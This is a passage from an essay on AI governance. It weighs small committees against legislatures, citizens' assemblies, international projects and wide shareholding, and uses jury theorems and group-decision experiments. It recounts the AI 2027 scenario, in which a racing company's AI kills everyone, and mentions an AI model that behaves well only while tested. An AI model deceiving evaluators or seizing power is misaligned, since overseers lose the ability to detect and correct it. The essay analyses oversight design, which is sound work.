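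The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. If one of the six had voted the other way, the result would have been a tie. In the story's other ending, the company races ahead and its AI kills everyone. Humanity's survival therefore depends on a single vote, but that is still better than relying on OpenBrain's chief executive, who pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise that would let work continue at almost full speed.

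The government then merges OpenBrain with its American rivals, and the committee grows to between ten and twenty people. About half are technology executives and the rest are officials, including the President. The committee's main power is over the Spec, the document that sets out the goals and rules the AI should follow, and every member must approve any change to it. All members, their staff and their AI assistants can also read the logs of everyone's conversations with the models, so no member can secretly ask a superintelligence how to get rid of the others.

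These rules are tested before the 2028 election. The AI could be the best campaign adviser in the world, but the members support different candidates and none can use it in secret. They agree to give both major parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because a member might otherwise go to the press or Congress. When the opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AI, the Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow.

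The committee is weaker in other ways. The President consults it about China but makes the decision himself. Members can monitor one another through the logs, but the public cannot monitor them, so the rules protect the committee from a plot by one member better than they protect everyone else from the committee.

The paper warns of this second danger. It argues that the arrangement cannot last, because people will eventually realise how much power the committee has and demand that this power return to democratic institutions. The members must then either surrender it or use the AI to subvert democracy, possibly after purging some of their colleagues. If they subvert democracy, they could probably keep power indefinitely. Some members may want to rule, while others may have broken the law while gaining power and fear that an AI working for the public would find out. The AI could also make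 a takeover tempting by offering a plan with little risk and no violence, perhaps one that kept the appearance of democracy.

The paper also describes how the committee might give up power. Members who favour democracy could expose a plot to Congress, which would have a real chance of prevailing if a divided committee could not turn all the AIs against it. But if handing control to Congress required a change to the Spec, the unanimity rule would let any one of the ten to twenty members veto it.

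This is fiction, so it cannot show how often such a committee would behave well. It is also presented as a forecast, not a recommendation. In July 2026 Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, presented a plan that lists concentrated power among the problems a slower pace could ease. The plan calls for a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, with several companies in several countries advancing gradually over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

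### Members who are not independent

The low risk of misuse under a 3-of-5 rule depends on the members deciding independently. If all five do whatever one person wants, the effective number is one and the risk is 5% again. Partial dependence also does a lot of damage. Suppose there is a probability r that the five act as a bloc under one person, and that otherwise they are independent. The risk of misuse is then

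r × 5% + (1 − r) × 0.12%.

If r is 20%, the risk is about 1.1%, roughly nine times what it would be with full independence. Enlarging the committee to seven, with four votes needed, lowers the risk only to about 1.0%. Choosing members who are more independent of one another would help far more than adding two seats.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* points out that concentrated power probably means fewer value systems among the people who shape the future. A dictator's dependants, for example, may be unwilling to argue for values the dictator does not hold. A small group may have a similar problem if its members think alike, and the paper gives the example of officials from the same presidential administration. The members of such a group could all vote honestly and without pressure, and still make the same moral mistake.

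Even members who start out independent may collude, and a small committee makes this easier. A plotter on a board of five needs two recruits for a majority, while one on a board of 16 needs eight. If each person approached has a 10% chance of reporting the plot, it stays secret with a probability of 81% on the smaller board and 43% on the larger one. In an assembly of 500, the plotter would need 250 recruits and would have practically no chance of keeping the plot secret. Members of a small committee can easily talk in private, which lets them act quickly but also helps them conspire. Hamilton distrusted councils of this size for that reason.

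### Mixed backgrounds, outside appointment and fixed terms

Defenders of small committees answer that designers can choose members who are unlikely to think alike or conspire. In AI 2027, the committee's mix of political loyalties does more than any written rule to keep the election fair. A real example comes from the 2017 negotiation, when Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that Altman had been a "genuine counterbalance" to him and that they had been much worse at it.

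They also explained that they had been afraid of damaging the relationship and had let the prospect of financial returns within two or three years guide their decisions. According to Piedmont Exedra, Brockman later testified that Musk cut off his donations to pressure the others. A varied committee will not help much if one member pays for everything, because members need money and careers that do not depend on the person they may have to oppose.

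Variety can also conflict with expertise. Musk wanted every director to have a deep understanding of technology and at least a basic understanding of AI. That would help a board question engineers, but it would narrow the choice to people who may have worked together, invested in one another's companies or come to share the same assumptions. A committee could reduce this problem by hiring technical advisers and choosing a few members for their knowledge of law, government or security.

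Outside appointment stops the people in control from choosing who judges them. It works best when no single outsider fills too many seats. If three institutions each appoint three members of a nine-member committee, and decisions need five votes, no institution's appointees can pass or block a decision alone, though those of any two institutions can do both. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, is a single outside body that chooses four of seven directors. Musk's plan drew directors from several sources, but any two sitting directors could have rejected a newcomer, and such a veto favours candidates who seem unlikely to cause trouble.

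A fixed term protects members who vote against the people in charge, as long as nobody can dismiss them early. It works better if members cannot serve again, because hoping for reappointment gives them another reason to please those people. If nine members serve nine-year terms and one seat opens each year, someone who gains control of every new appointment still needs at least four years to fill the five seats that make a majority.

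AI development may not leave that much time. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the committee begins work in October 2027 and superintelligence arrives the following April. On that timetable, no member's term would expire before the most important decisions were made, and the committee's independence would depend almost entirely on who chose its first members.

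## The case for a broad body

A broad body might be a legislature, an assembly chosen by lottery, a group of governments or a company's shareholders. The argument for one usually starts from legitimacy, the idea that people should have a say in decisions that bind them, even if a smaller group would decide equally well. People can stop using a chatbot they dislike, but they can't opt out of the effects of AI that makes their profession obsolete or helps a stranger build a weapon.

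*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) complains that a handful of executives and officials make these decisions in private, without political accountability. In September 2026, for example, the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary White House accord to regulate themselves, without a vote in Congress. In polls that Austin cites, 57% of Americans favour immediate federal regulation and 86% would support independent safety standards even if these slowed development. The polls are better evidence that people want regulation than that they want to make the decisions themselves, because anyone happy to leave the decisions to a strict regulator could have given the same answers.

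In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore makes a similar complaint about experts. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement in July 2026 calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act. Landemore points out that it mentions society only as a beneficiary.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) lists three common justifications for democracy: it makes the use of power legitimate, it treats people as moral equals and protects them from domination, and it draws on knowledge that a small group would lack. The third depends on whether larger groups make better decisions. The other two could justify a broad body even if its decisions were slightly worse.

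Domination here means living under someone who could interfere with you at will, even if they never do. Domination is an objection to Seth Herd's kind ruler however the ruler behaves. The ruler's subjects might be rich and content, but they would have no protection if the ruler changed.

Having a say can mean anything from answering a survey to making the final decision. Ovadya and colleagues distinguish six levels, according to how much power a company or government hands over.

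| Level | What the democratic process does | What the company or government can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Decide everything |
| 1 | Gives advice when asked | Interpret the advice as it likes |
| 2 | Writes a decision that is ready to carry out | Amend or veto it by a procedure set in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | Choose when to ask, and about what |
| 4 | Also starts automatically under agreed conditions | Set those conditions beforehand |
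| 5 | Decides when and how to use such processes | Nothing within the area it has handed over |

A broad body has decisive control over a question only at level 3 or above. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI should follow, trained a research model on the answers and later used one of the resulting principles in a public model. This was level 1, because Anthropic chose the question and decided how much of the answer to adopt. A company can use different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues give the example of level 2 for releasing a model and level 4 for the document that sets out how it should behave.

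### A legislature

Legislatures can already make binding law. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed that Congress ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines this as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Work on other advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to show the department their plans before development and obtain its approval before deployment (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

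Congress would make the largest decision, the ban, and delegate the rest. The department would approve or refuse each model, with scientific advice from a new board. If a single secretary headed the department, as in other departments, one appointee could block a release under a law written by the 535 members of Congress. That appointee might also have to decide what counts as "a broad range of tasks", and so which existing models the ban covers. The department could not order a release, so a company could still keep a model to itself.

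The same month, senators discussed a narrower idea that would also rely on one official. It would let the commerce secretary ask AI developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

### A citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who study a question together and then decide or advise on it. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* recommends these assemblies to keep a narrow elite from deciding how AI develops. When a fair lottery fills the seats, no one can buy one, and members don't owe their positions to anyone.

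In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar who called Anthropic's trust a gamble on five people's character, proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years. After a three-month briefing, they would choose three constitutions, the documents that set out the values a model should follow. Candidates could come from AI companies, research groups, or any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. To qualify for federal contracts, a model would have to follow one of the three chosen constitutions.

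The council would only choose among sets of values. A government testing centre would vet the candidates, and companies would still train and release the models. A company could ignore the council if it gave up federal contracts, though Frazier expects few to do so. The council would therefore have decisive control over which models qualify for government work, but only influence over other models.

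A lottery can leave out small minorities, especially when the body is small. If 1% of the population holds some view, a simple random draw of 100 people has a 63% chance of including at least one person who holds it. With 40 people, the chance is 33%. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a 40-person assembly that met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals.

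Landemore would go further and hold national and local assemblies around the world, leading up to a global one. She does not expect the global assembly's constitution for AI to be legally binding, so the assembly would have no decisive control over any AI system. She compares the constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments damage their reputations by ignoring.

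### An international project with weighted votes

An American law or council would shape models that people use everywhere, though about 96% of the world's people are not American. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests that nine founding governments develop AGI together: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project.

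The plan is modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because AGI is likely to have mainly commercial uses.

Votes would depend on shares in the project. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that refrain from training their own frontier models, and further members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could also buy non-voting shares.

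A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These include limits on the AI's goals, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. The governments would leave development to one or more companies, such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

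The nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, only just over two-thirds. If even one of them disagreed, the others would usually need support from outside the group. But the balance changes as companies buy shares. If companies bought the whole 23%, and the project counted only shares that carry votes, the American share would be

52 / 77 ≈ 67.5%.

The United States would then have two-thirds of the votes by itself, and the requirement for six founders would be the only formal check on it. The draft treaty at the end of Forethought's proposal omits that requirement.

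Technical measures would provide another check. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The leaders of all nine would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres, half of which would be on American soil.

Forethought concedes that this group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries a real say. In practice the project would be a small committee of governments, and its breadth would come from the voters who can replace those governments.

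### Wide shareholding

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes spreading control by letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in the companies that develop AGI, perhaps with a cap of about 20% for any one country. Shareholders would receive profits and votes, while managers would still choose research and products. The host government could block anything it considered unsafe, but would promise not to nationalise the company. To make that promise credible, foreign governments could hold keys that let a large enough share of them, such as two-thirds, halt the data centres.

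Bostrom argues that share ownership open to investors worldwide would be fairer than an American national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction f of the population owns everything in equal shares, the coefficient is 1 − f. Americans are 4.2% of humanity, so a project in which every American had an equal stake would score 0.96. He estimates that share ownership worldwide scores about 0.90–0.92, which is slightly more equal.

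But the Gini coefficient does not measure how few people can form a majority. If every American had one vote in a national project, a majority would take about 170 million people. The richest 1% of the world, about 80 million people, own almost half of its wealth, and Bostrom thinks shares are probably even more concentrated. A majority of the shares could therefore belong to fewer than 170 million people.

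The number of people with effective control could be far smaller. Bostrom acknowledges that three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies, and some shares in his own illustration carry 1,000 votes each. Anyone can now buy Anthropic's Class A shares, but its founders control 50.1% of the general vote.

Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would each have very little influence. He replies that they would probably have even less under an American national project or a privately held company, and that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf.

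### How many powerholders would be best

Forethought also argues for large numbers on grounds other than fairness. *The value of moral diversity* estimates that the best number of powerholders for reaching a near-ideal future is between 10,000 and 1,000,000. It assumes that one moral view is correct, the one the paper's author would endorse on reflection, and that doubling the resources devoted to that view doubles the value produced.

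The model begins with three types of people:

- Bodhisattvas want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing societies of many kinds.
- Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.
- Easygoers want a good life in our own galaxy and care little about what happens far beyond it.

After AI has transformed the economy, the powerholders bid for resources in space. Easygoers push up prices nearby, but distant galaxies remain cheap, so bodhisattvas and rivals divide those between them. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal wealth, the share of the possible value that humanity achieves is

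B / (R + B).

With three bodhisattvas and one rival, it is 75%. With no bodhisattvas it is zero, however pleasant life may be for the easygoers.

A small group will probably contain no bodhisattva, but each randomly chosen person added raises the chance of including one. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, the chance of finding at least one is about 0.1% among ten randomly chosen people and 63% among 10,000, according to the formula behind Herd's case against universal access.

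Rivals limit the gain from adding powerholders. Let p be the proportion of bodhisattvas and q the proportion of rivals. Once at least one person of either type is present, bodhisattvas receive an average share of p / (p + q). If the two types are equally common, that share is one half, and adding more powerholders will not raise it.

The paper then adds destroyers, people who would ruin the whole future if they could, perhaps by triggering a physical catastrophe that spreads through the universe. One is enough to reduce the value to zero. If d is the proportion of destroyers and N the number of powerholders, the expected value is

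p / (p + q) × [(1 − d)ᴺ − (1 − d − p − q)ᴺ].

The first term in the square brackets is the chance that the group contains no destroyer. The second subtracts the chance that everyone is an easygoer. The table assumes one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people. Its last column adds one destroyer per 100,000.

| Powerholders | Chance of at least one bodhisattva | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
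|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 0.002% |

Adding people to a small group is nearly all benefit, because a group without a bodhisattva has little to lose. Once the group is large enough that it probably has one, each newcomer mainly adds a risk of destruction. The paper's rough guess is that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people are destroyers, which makes the best number about 10,000. The paper also rates the chance that one person could do so much damage as rather low, so it gives destroyers less weight than the benefits of diversity.

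A large group can also agree to fund shared goods that its members would not fund alone. Suppose everyone spends mostly on private goals but values each unit spent on some shared good at a thousandth of a unit spent on themselves. If 1,000 people agree to contribute one unit each, each loses one unit and gains 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so they break even. Any larger group gains from the deal. According to the paper, some shared goods might need up to a million contributors, all of whom would have to be able to make such an agreement.

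The other benefit comes from powerholders challenging one another as equals, and a group of ten to 100 is enough to get most of it. A larger group might also include someone who would use AI to search every known system of values for ideas that others had missed. The paper's guess is that between one in ten and one in 10,000 people would do this.

These results depend heavily on guesses. To estimate how common bodhisattvas are, the paper multiplies three proportions: 0.1–50% of people have a strong enough commitment to doing good, 10–50% of those would reflect in the right way, and 1–100% of those start with the right intuitions. The product ranges from one in a million to one in four. A group of ten has a 94% chance of containing a bodhisattva if the proportion is one in four, but even a group of 10,000 has only a 1% chance if it is one in a million. If more than a tenth of people were rivals,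 a few bodhisattvas would add little whatever the size of the group.

The model also treats powerholders as if they differed as much as randomly chosen people. Real powerholders would be more alike, especially if a close-knit group had seized power. Suppose 10,000 powerholders are split into 100 factions, and everyone in a faction has the same values. The group is then equivalent to only 100 independent people, and the chance that it includes a bodhisattva falls from 63% to about 1%. Ten thousand employees of one company would therefore be much less useful than 10,000 people drawn by lot from the whole world.

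The paper leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the tendency of coups to favour bad people. Its author thinks including these would raise the best number of people. I trust the direction of the model's result more than its numbers, because if good values are rare, a handful of similar people will probably lack them.

### Whose values count and who authorises

In the moral-diversity model, each powerholder has their own resources to spend rather than a vote on a joint decision. One bodhisattva among 10,000 owners could buy distant galaxies and use them well, but in a majority vote could be outvoted 9,999 to one. The model therefore supports letting many people's values shape the future, but it doesn't settle how many people should approve the release of an AI system.

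Debates about control often conflate whose values should count with how many people must act. Suppose an electorate of 200 million adopts a rule against publishing the weights of any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Five keyholders apply the rule, and any three of them can authorise a release. The rule reflects the values of the whole electorate, even though only three people need to act. A thief would still have to compromise three keyholders, and the keyholders can meet on the day a decision is needed.

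Requiring three of the five keyholders to agree guards against destroyers, who can act alone in the model, just as it guards against misuse on a committee. If one person in 100,000 is a destroyer and the keyholders are independent, this requirement lowers the risk from about one in 20,000, when any of the five can act alone, to about one in 100 trillion. A society can therefore take account of many people's values without giving each of them the power to destroy everything.

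In *AI 2027*, the same committee of ten to twenty people approves the AI's goals and controls its use. Frazier's council separates these roles, with citizens choosing the values and companies running the models. In Forethought's international project, the founding governments both vote on the AI's goals and hold the keys to its weights.

Separation works only if the keyholders follow the rules. In the example, they still have to judge whether a model "could help a novice", and the vaguer the rule, the more the outcome depends on their own values. To prevent the three keyholders from ignoring it, the electorate of 200 million would need independent tests of the models, a record of what the keyholders approved and a way to replace them without their consent.

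### Secrecy, expertise and speed

Larger groups are more likely to leak secrets. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, stayed secret partly because only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed. Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. Bostrom also doubts that an international project with staff from nearly 200 countries could prevent espionage.

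One reply is that voters and assemblies can decide many questions about values without secret information. People don't need to see a model's weights to discuss how much risk of an engineered pandemic they would accept in return for faster medical research. The reply is less convincing when the secret is what a new model can do. A legislature could share that information with a few members who have security clearance, but those members would then be a small committee on that question.

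Most citizens and legislators also lack technical expertise. Frazier reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has raised the possibility of democratic institutions shaping AI constitutions but doubted that current legislatures could manage such a technical task. Defenders of assemblies answer that experts can explain what a model does, while the public decides which risks are worth taking. Landemore adds that public input can improve a model. A model that Anthropic trained on principles chosen by about 1,000 Americans gave less biased answers in some areas than its standard model. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the participants chose principles and did not have to judge whether a system was safe.

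Experts who brief an assembly can also steer it. In Frazier's plan, specialists from government and industry would write the training materials, and the government's testing centre would vet the constitutions before the council saw them. Letting critics of the industry choose some of the speakers would help limit this influence.

The hardest objection to answer is that a broad body may act too slowly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that in September 2026 Congress had three AI bills and no timetable for a vote on any of them. Senator Mark Warner said that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment". Bostrom compares fast AI development to a military campaign, which commanders have to direct as events unfold because nobody can write regulations quickly enough.

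*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes dividing the work so that the assembly, which is slow, would never have to meet during an emergency. The assembly would set out values and the limits of emergency action in advance. Officials would investigate incidents and respond within those limits, and the assembly would later review whether they had acted legitimately. However, the assembly could not foresee every kind of emergency.

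Landemore wants to make public consultation faster. Companies could use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people the same questions in one week, and produce a draft constitution within months. Live online discussions and then citizens' assemblies would revise it if time allowed. But the companies the constitution is meant to guide would control the models used to ask the questions and summarise the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that 25 leading models often had more extreme values than the average person in the countries surveyed, and tended to flatten moral differences. She suggests using several models to check one another, but admits that a few companies would still control them all. An independent body could reduce that problem by choosing the questions and publishing a random sample of the original answers, so outsiders could check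 the summary.

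## Do larger groups make fewer mistakes?

One argument for a larger group is that its members together know things a smaller group would miss. If that knowledge led to better decisions, the larger group would approve fewer dangerous AI models and reject fewer safe ones. That depends on how often each member is right and whether members tend to make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

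The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. He considered a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, when one of them is correct. His theorem has two conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). Every member has the same probability p of being right, which must be more than one half, and members are right or wrong independently of one another. If the number of members n is odd, a majority takes at least m = (n + 1)/2 votes. The chance that the majority is right is then

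P(n) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from m to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose the i members who are right. Take three people who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time.

Condorcet proved that if members vote independently and each is right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. But if members are right less than half the time, a larger group does worse.

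| Members | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 64.8% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 68.3% | 94.2% |
| 9 | 26.7% | 73.3% | 98.0% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Skill matters more than numbers in groups of this size. It takes 17 people who are each right 60% of the time to match one person who is right 80% of the time.

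People who are usually right can still be wrong most of the time about a particular kind of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trials in which witnesses seem honest but are lying. An AI model that behaves well only while people are testing it would pose a similar problem. Most of the evidence would wrongly suggest that the model is safe, and adding directors to review that evidence would make a mistaken approval more likely.

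### Errors that members share

Condorcet's independence condition almost never holds. A secret ballot stops members from copying one another's votes, but they can still all be swayed by the same evidence, the same training or even the same hot room. The directors of an AI company usually read the same safety report, so if it is misleading, they will tend to make the same mistake.

Suppose all the directors read the same report, which is sound nine times in ten. Each director is right 80% of the time when the report is sound and 20% of the time when it is misleading. Overall, a single director is right 74% of the time, a majority of three directors 82%, and a majority of nine 88%. No board, however large, can exceed 90%, because the majority of a large board is almost always wrong when the report is misleading.

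Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a general theorem in which large groups can be wrong but are still more likely to be right than small ones. They assume that members' chance of being right varies from question to question, and that any chance above one half comes up at least as often as the chance equally far below it. For example, a chance of 80% must come up at least as often as a chance of 20%.

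For numerical estimates there is a simple way to measure how much shared error costs. Suppose n people each estimate the probability that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the group takes the average. Each estimate has variance σ², a measure of how widely it scatters around the truth, and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

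An average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people to which the group is equivalent:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| People in the group | Equivalent number if ρ = 0.1 | Equivalent number if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
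| No limit | 10 | 3.3 |

The average estimate of five people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 is more accurate than that of any number of people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3. The formula covers averages, so it does not apply exactly to yes-or-no votes. It also leaves out any bias the whole group shares. If everyone tends to estimate the risk ten points too low, the average will tend to be ten points too low as well.

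### When a small group beats a large one

In some models, adding members beyond a certain size even makes a group less accurate. Mirta Galesic considered committees that face many questions over the years without knowing which will be hard. Most experts get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. *Social learning strategies* (Galesic, 2017) reports that experts forecasting elections were right 88% of the time on easy questions and 34% on hard ones. The figures were 81% and 41% for medical diagnosis, and 86% and 43% for economic forecasts.

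If eight questions in ten are easy, the election figures imply that one expert is right 77.2% of the time. A group of three is right 82.2% of the time, a group of five 83.3%, and a group of nine 82.9%. A group of 101 is right only 80% of the time, because it gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong.

This result is compatible with Dietrich and Spiekermann's because the assumptions differ. To meet their condition, questions that an expert has a 66% chance of getting right would have to be at least as common as questions with a 34% chance, and Galesic's example has no 66% questions. One expert is already right on most easy questions, so a larger group can improve accuracy only a little on those, but it can reduce accuracy a lot on the hard ones.

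Galesic concludes that where surprising mistakes are possible, groups of five to nine can do as well as larger ones or better. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, gives a range of five to seven. The exact number matters little, since groups of five and nine differ by less than half a percentage point in the example above. The harm each mistake does matters more. If an error on a hard question does four times as much damage as one on an easy question, the best size in the example falls to three, which is barely better than one person.

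Small groups can also do better when the questions are all equally hard. The biologists Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, modelled animals that choose between two options, such as two feeding places. Each animal follows either a cue that it observes independently or one that looks the same to the whole group. Let q be the probability that an animal follows the independent cue, and r the probability that this cue is right. A very large group is sure to choose correctly only if

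q × r > ½.

Otherwise the animals with correct independent information fall short of a majority, and the shared cue decides the outcome.

The same model can describe a board. Suppose each director has a 60% chance of relying on their own examination of an AI model and a 40% chance of relying on the company's report, and that each is right 70% of the time. Then q × r is 0.42, which is too low. A majority vote is right 70% of the time with one director, 78% with nine and about 72% with 101, and it falls back towards 70% as the board grows further. On a large board, the report determines the result of almost every vote, even though most directors ignore it. On a small board, chance sometimes produces a majority who examined the AI model themselves and judged it correctly, even when the report is wrong.

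Kao and Couzin also calculated the proportion of possible combinations of cue reliability for which larger groups always do better. It was half if all the animals followed the more reliable cue, and 18% if they followed each cue in proportion to its reliability. When Kao and Couzin added disturbances that made the independent cue better or worse for everyone at once, the proportion was 7.6%. These are proportions of a model's possible settings, so they are weak evidence of how often real committees face such conditions.

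If nine directors put the same question to the same AI adviser, they may all get the same wrong answer, and each may take the others' agreement as confirmation. Using several different models would help only to the extent that their errors are independent, and models trained on similar data may make similar errors.

A large group can sometimes avoid this problem by dividing into smaller groups. According to *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, splitting a group into clusters can lower its effective size. This discards some information but may improve decisions when members' opinions are correlated.

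### Experiments with puzzles and interest rates

In 2006 Patrick Laughlin and colleagues compared individuals with groups of two to five on a code-breaking puzzle in which ten letters each stood for a different digit. On every turn the players proposed a sum in letters, received the answer in letters, and guessed at the code. Larger groups solved the puzzle faster and used more sophisticated equations, but groups of four and five did no better than groups of three, according to the British Psychological Society.

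Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, found much the same with similar puzzles. Groups of three did better than pairs and people working alone, and they beat the best of three people who worked separately. Any three people are likely to include one good solver, so a group could match its best member just by recognising a good answer, but these groups did better than that.

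A group does not always do as well as the best of the same number of people working alone. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* compared groups of four with sets of four individuals, all trying to work out a hidden rule from examples. The groups were as good as the best of the four individuals at rejecting implausible ideas, but only as good as the second-best at finding the right rule. If that holds for safety reviews, a committee would be more useful for finding faults in a plan than for devising one.

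Anyone can check an answer to these puzzles once someone suggests it. Setting interest rates is closer to managing an AI system, because the situation keeps changing and the effects of a decision appear late. The economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan had students set monetary policy for a simulated economy. In their first experiment, at Princeton, individuals averaged 85.3 out of 100 and groups of five averaged 88.3. A replication with students at the London School of Economics also found that groups did better.

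Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated the experiment with 252 Berkeley students, split into 21 groups of four and 21 groups of eight. Each game lasted 20 simulated quarters. At some point in the first ten, demand permanently rose or fell, and random noise made the change hard to spot. Players lost ten points for every percentage point by which unemployment missed 5% or inflation missed 2%, and ten more each time they changed the interest rate. Each student played 12 games alone, then 12 in a group, then 12 more alone.

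Groups scored 86.6 on average and individuals 81.1. Some of this gap may come from practice. The students averaged about 77 in their first solo games, which implies about 85 in their last ones, less than two points behind the groups. But they may have learned some of what they knew by then from playing in a group.

Going from four members to eight made much less difference, adding 2.3 points to the score. Once Blinder and Morgan allowed for the skill of the members, the gap fell to 1.3 points. When they also allowed for each group's best player, it was about one point and no longer statistically significant. Groups of eight were no quicker to react and no more likely to move the rate in the right direction at first. Their one clear advantage was that they changed the rate less often, by about 0.27 changes per game, when the average was about 2.25.

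Groups waited no longer than individuals before reacting, about 3.3 simulated quarters each, so they did not need to see more data first. This does not test Hamilton's argument that one person decides faster, because Blinder and Morgan measured the delay in simulated quarters rather than real time and put no limit on discussion.

In half of the groups, Blinder and Morgan appointed the student with the best solo score as leader, with double pay and a casting vote. These leaders had scored nearly 11 points more than their groupmates on average, yet their groups did no better than groups without a leader. The leaders had little real power, so this result is weak evidence about chief executives. Still, it does not support giving the most skilled member a larger say.

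Larger groups also have a motivation problem. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* describes 47 online teams of one to 32 people that mapped a crisis. Team members put in less effort than people working independently, although the largest teams still outperformed the same number of independent workers. Extra people add useful work because mapping can be divided into pieces, unlike a decision to release a model. A director who puts in less effort on that decision may rely on colleagues who are doing the same.

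### Juries of six and twelve

Juries provide the most evidence on groups of more than eight. *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size* (Saks and Marti, 1997) combined 17 studies that compared juries of six with juries of 12, covering 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors. The larger juries were more likely to include members of minority groups. They deliberated longer, failed to reach a verdict more often and may have remembered the testimony more accurately.

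None of these findings shows that 12 people reach the right verdict more often than six. In most real trials nobody knows for certain whether the defendant is guilty, so researchers measure things that ought to help, such as how much jurors remember and how long they discuss the case.

In 1970 the United States Supreme Court allowed six-person criminal juries, partly because it saw no real difference between their results and those of twelve-person juries. In June 2026 it agreed to reconsider that decision in a Florida case (Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors*). The defendant's lawyers rely mainly on what the word "jury" meant in 1791, so the Court could rule in his favour without addressing whether larger juries are more accurate.

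Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues (2026) do argue from research in *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*. They are scholars, including Saks, who are asking the court to require 12 jurors, so their selection of evidence favours one side. But their criticism of the 1970 ruling is easy to check. The court cited six sources as experiments, including one judge's impressions, an article about saving money and an announcement of a test that had not yet happened.

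The brief also reports that six-person juries are four times as likely as 12-person juries to award extremely low or high damages. Over two-thirds of the larger juries come close to the amount the whole community would award on average, compared with half of the smaller ones. This is expected, since the average of a larger sample varies less. The lower variation matters for a body that makes a single decision, because no later cases can balance out a bad draw of members.

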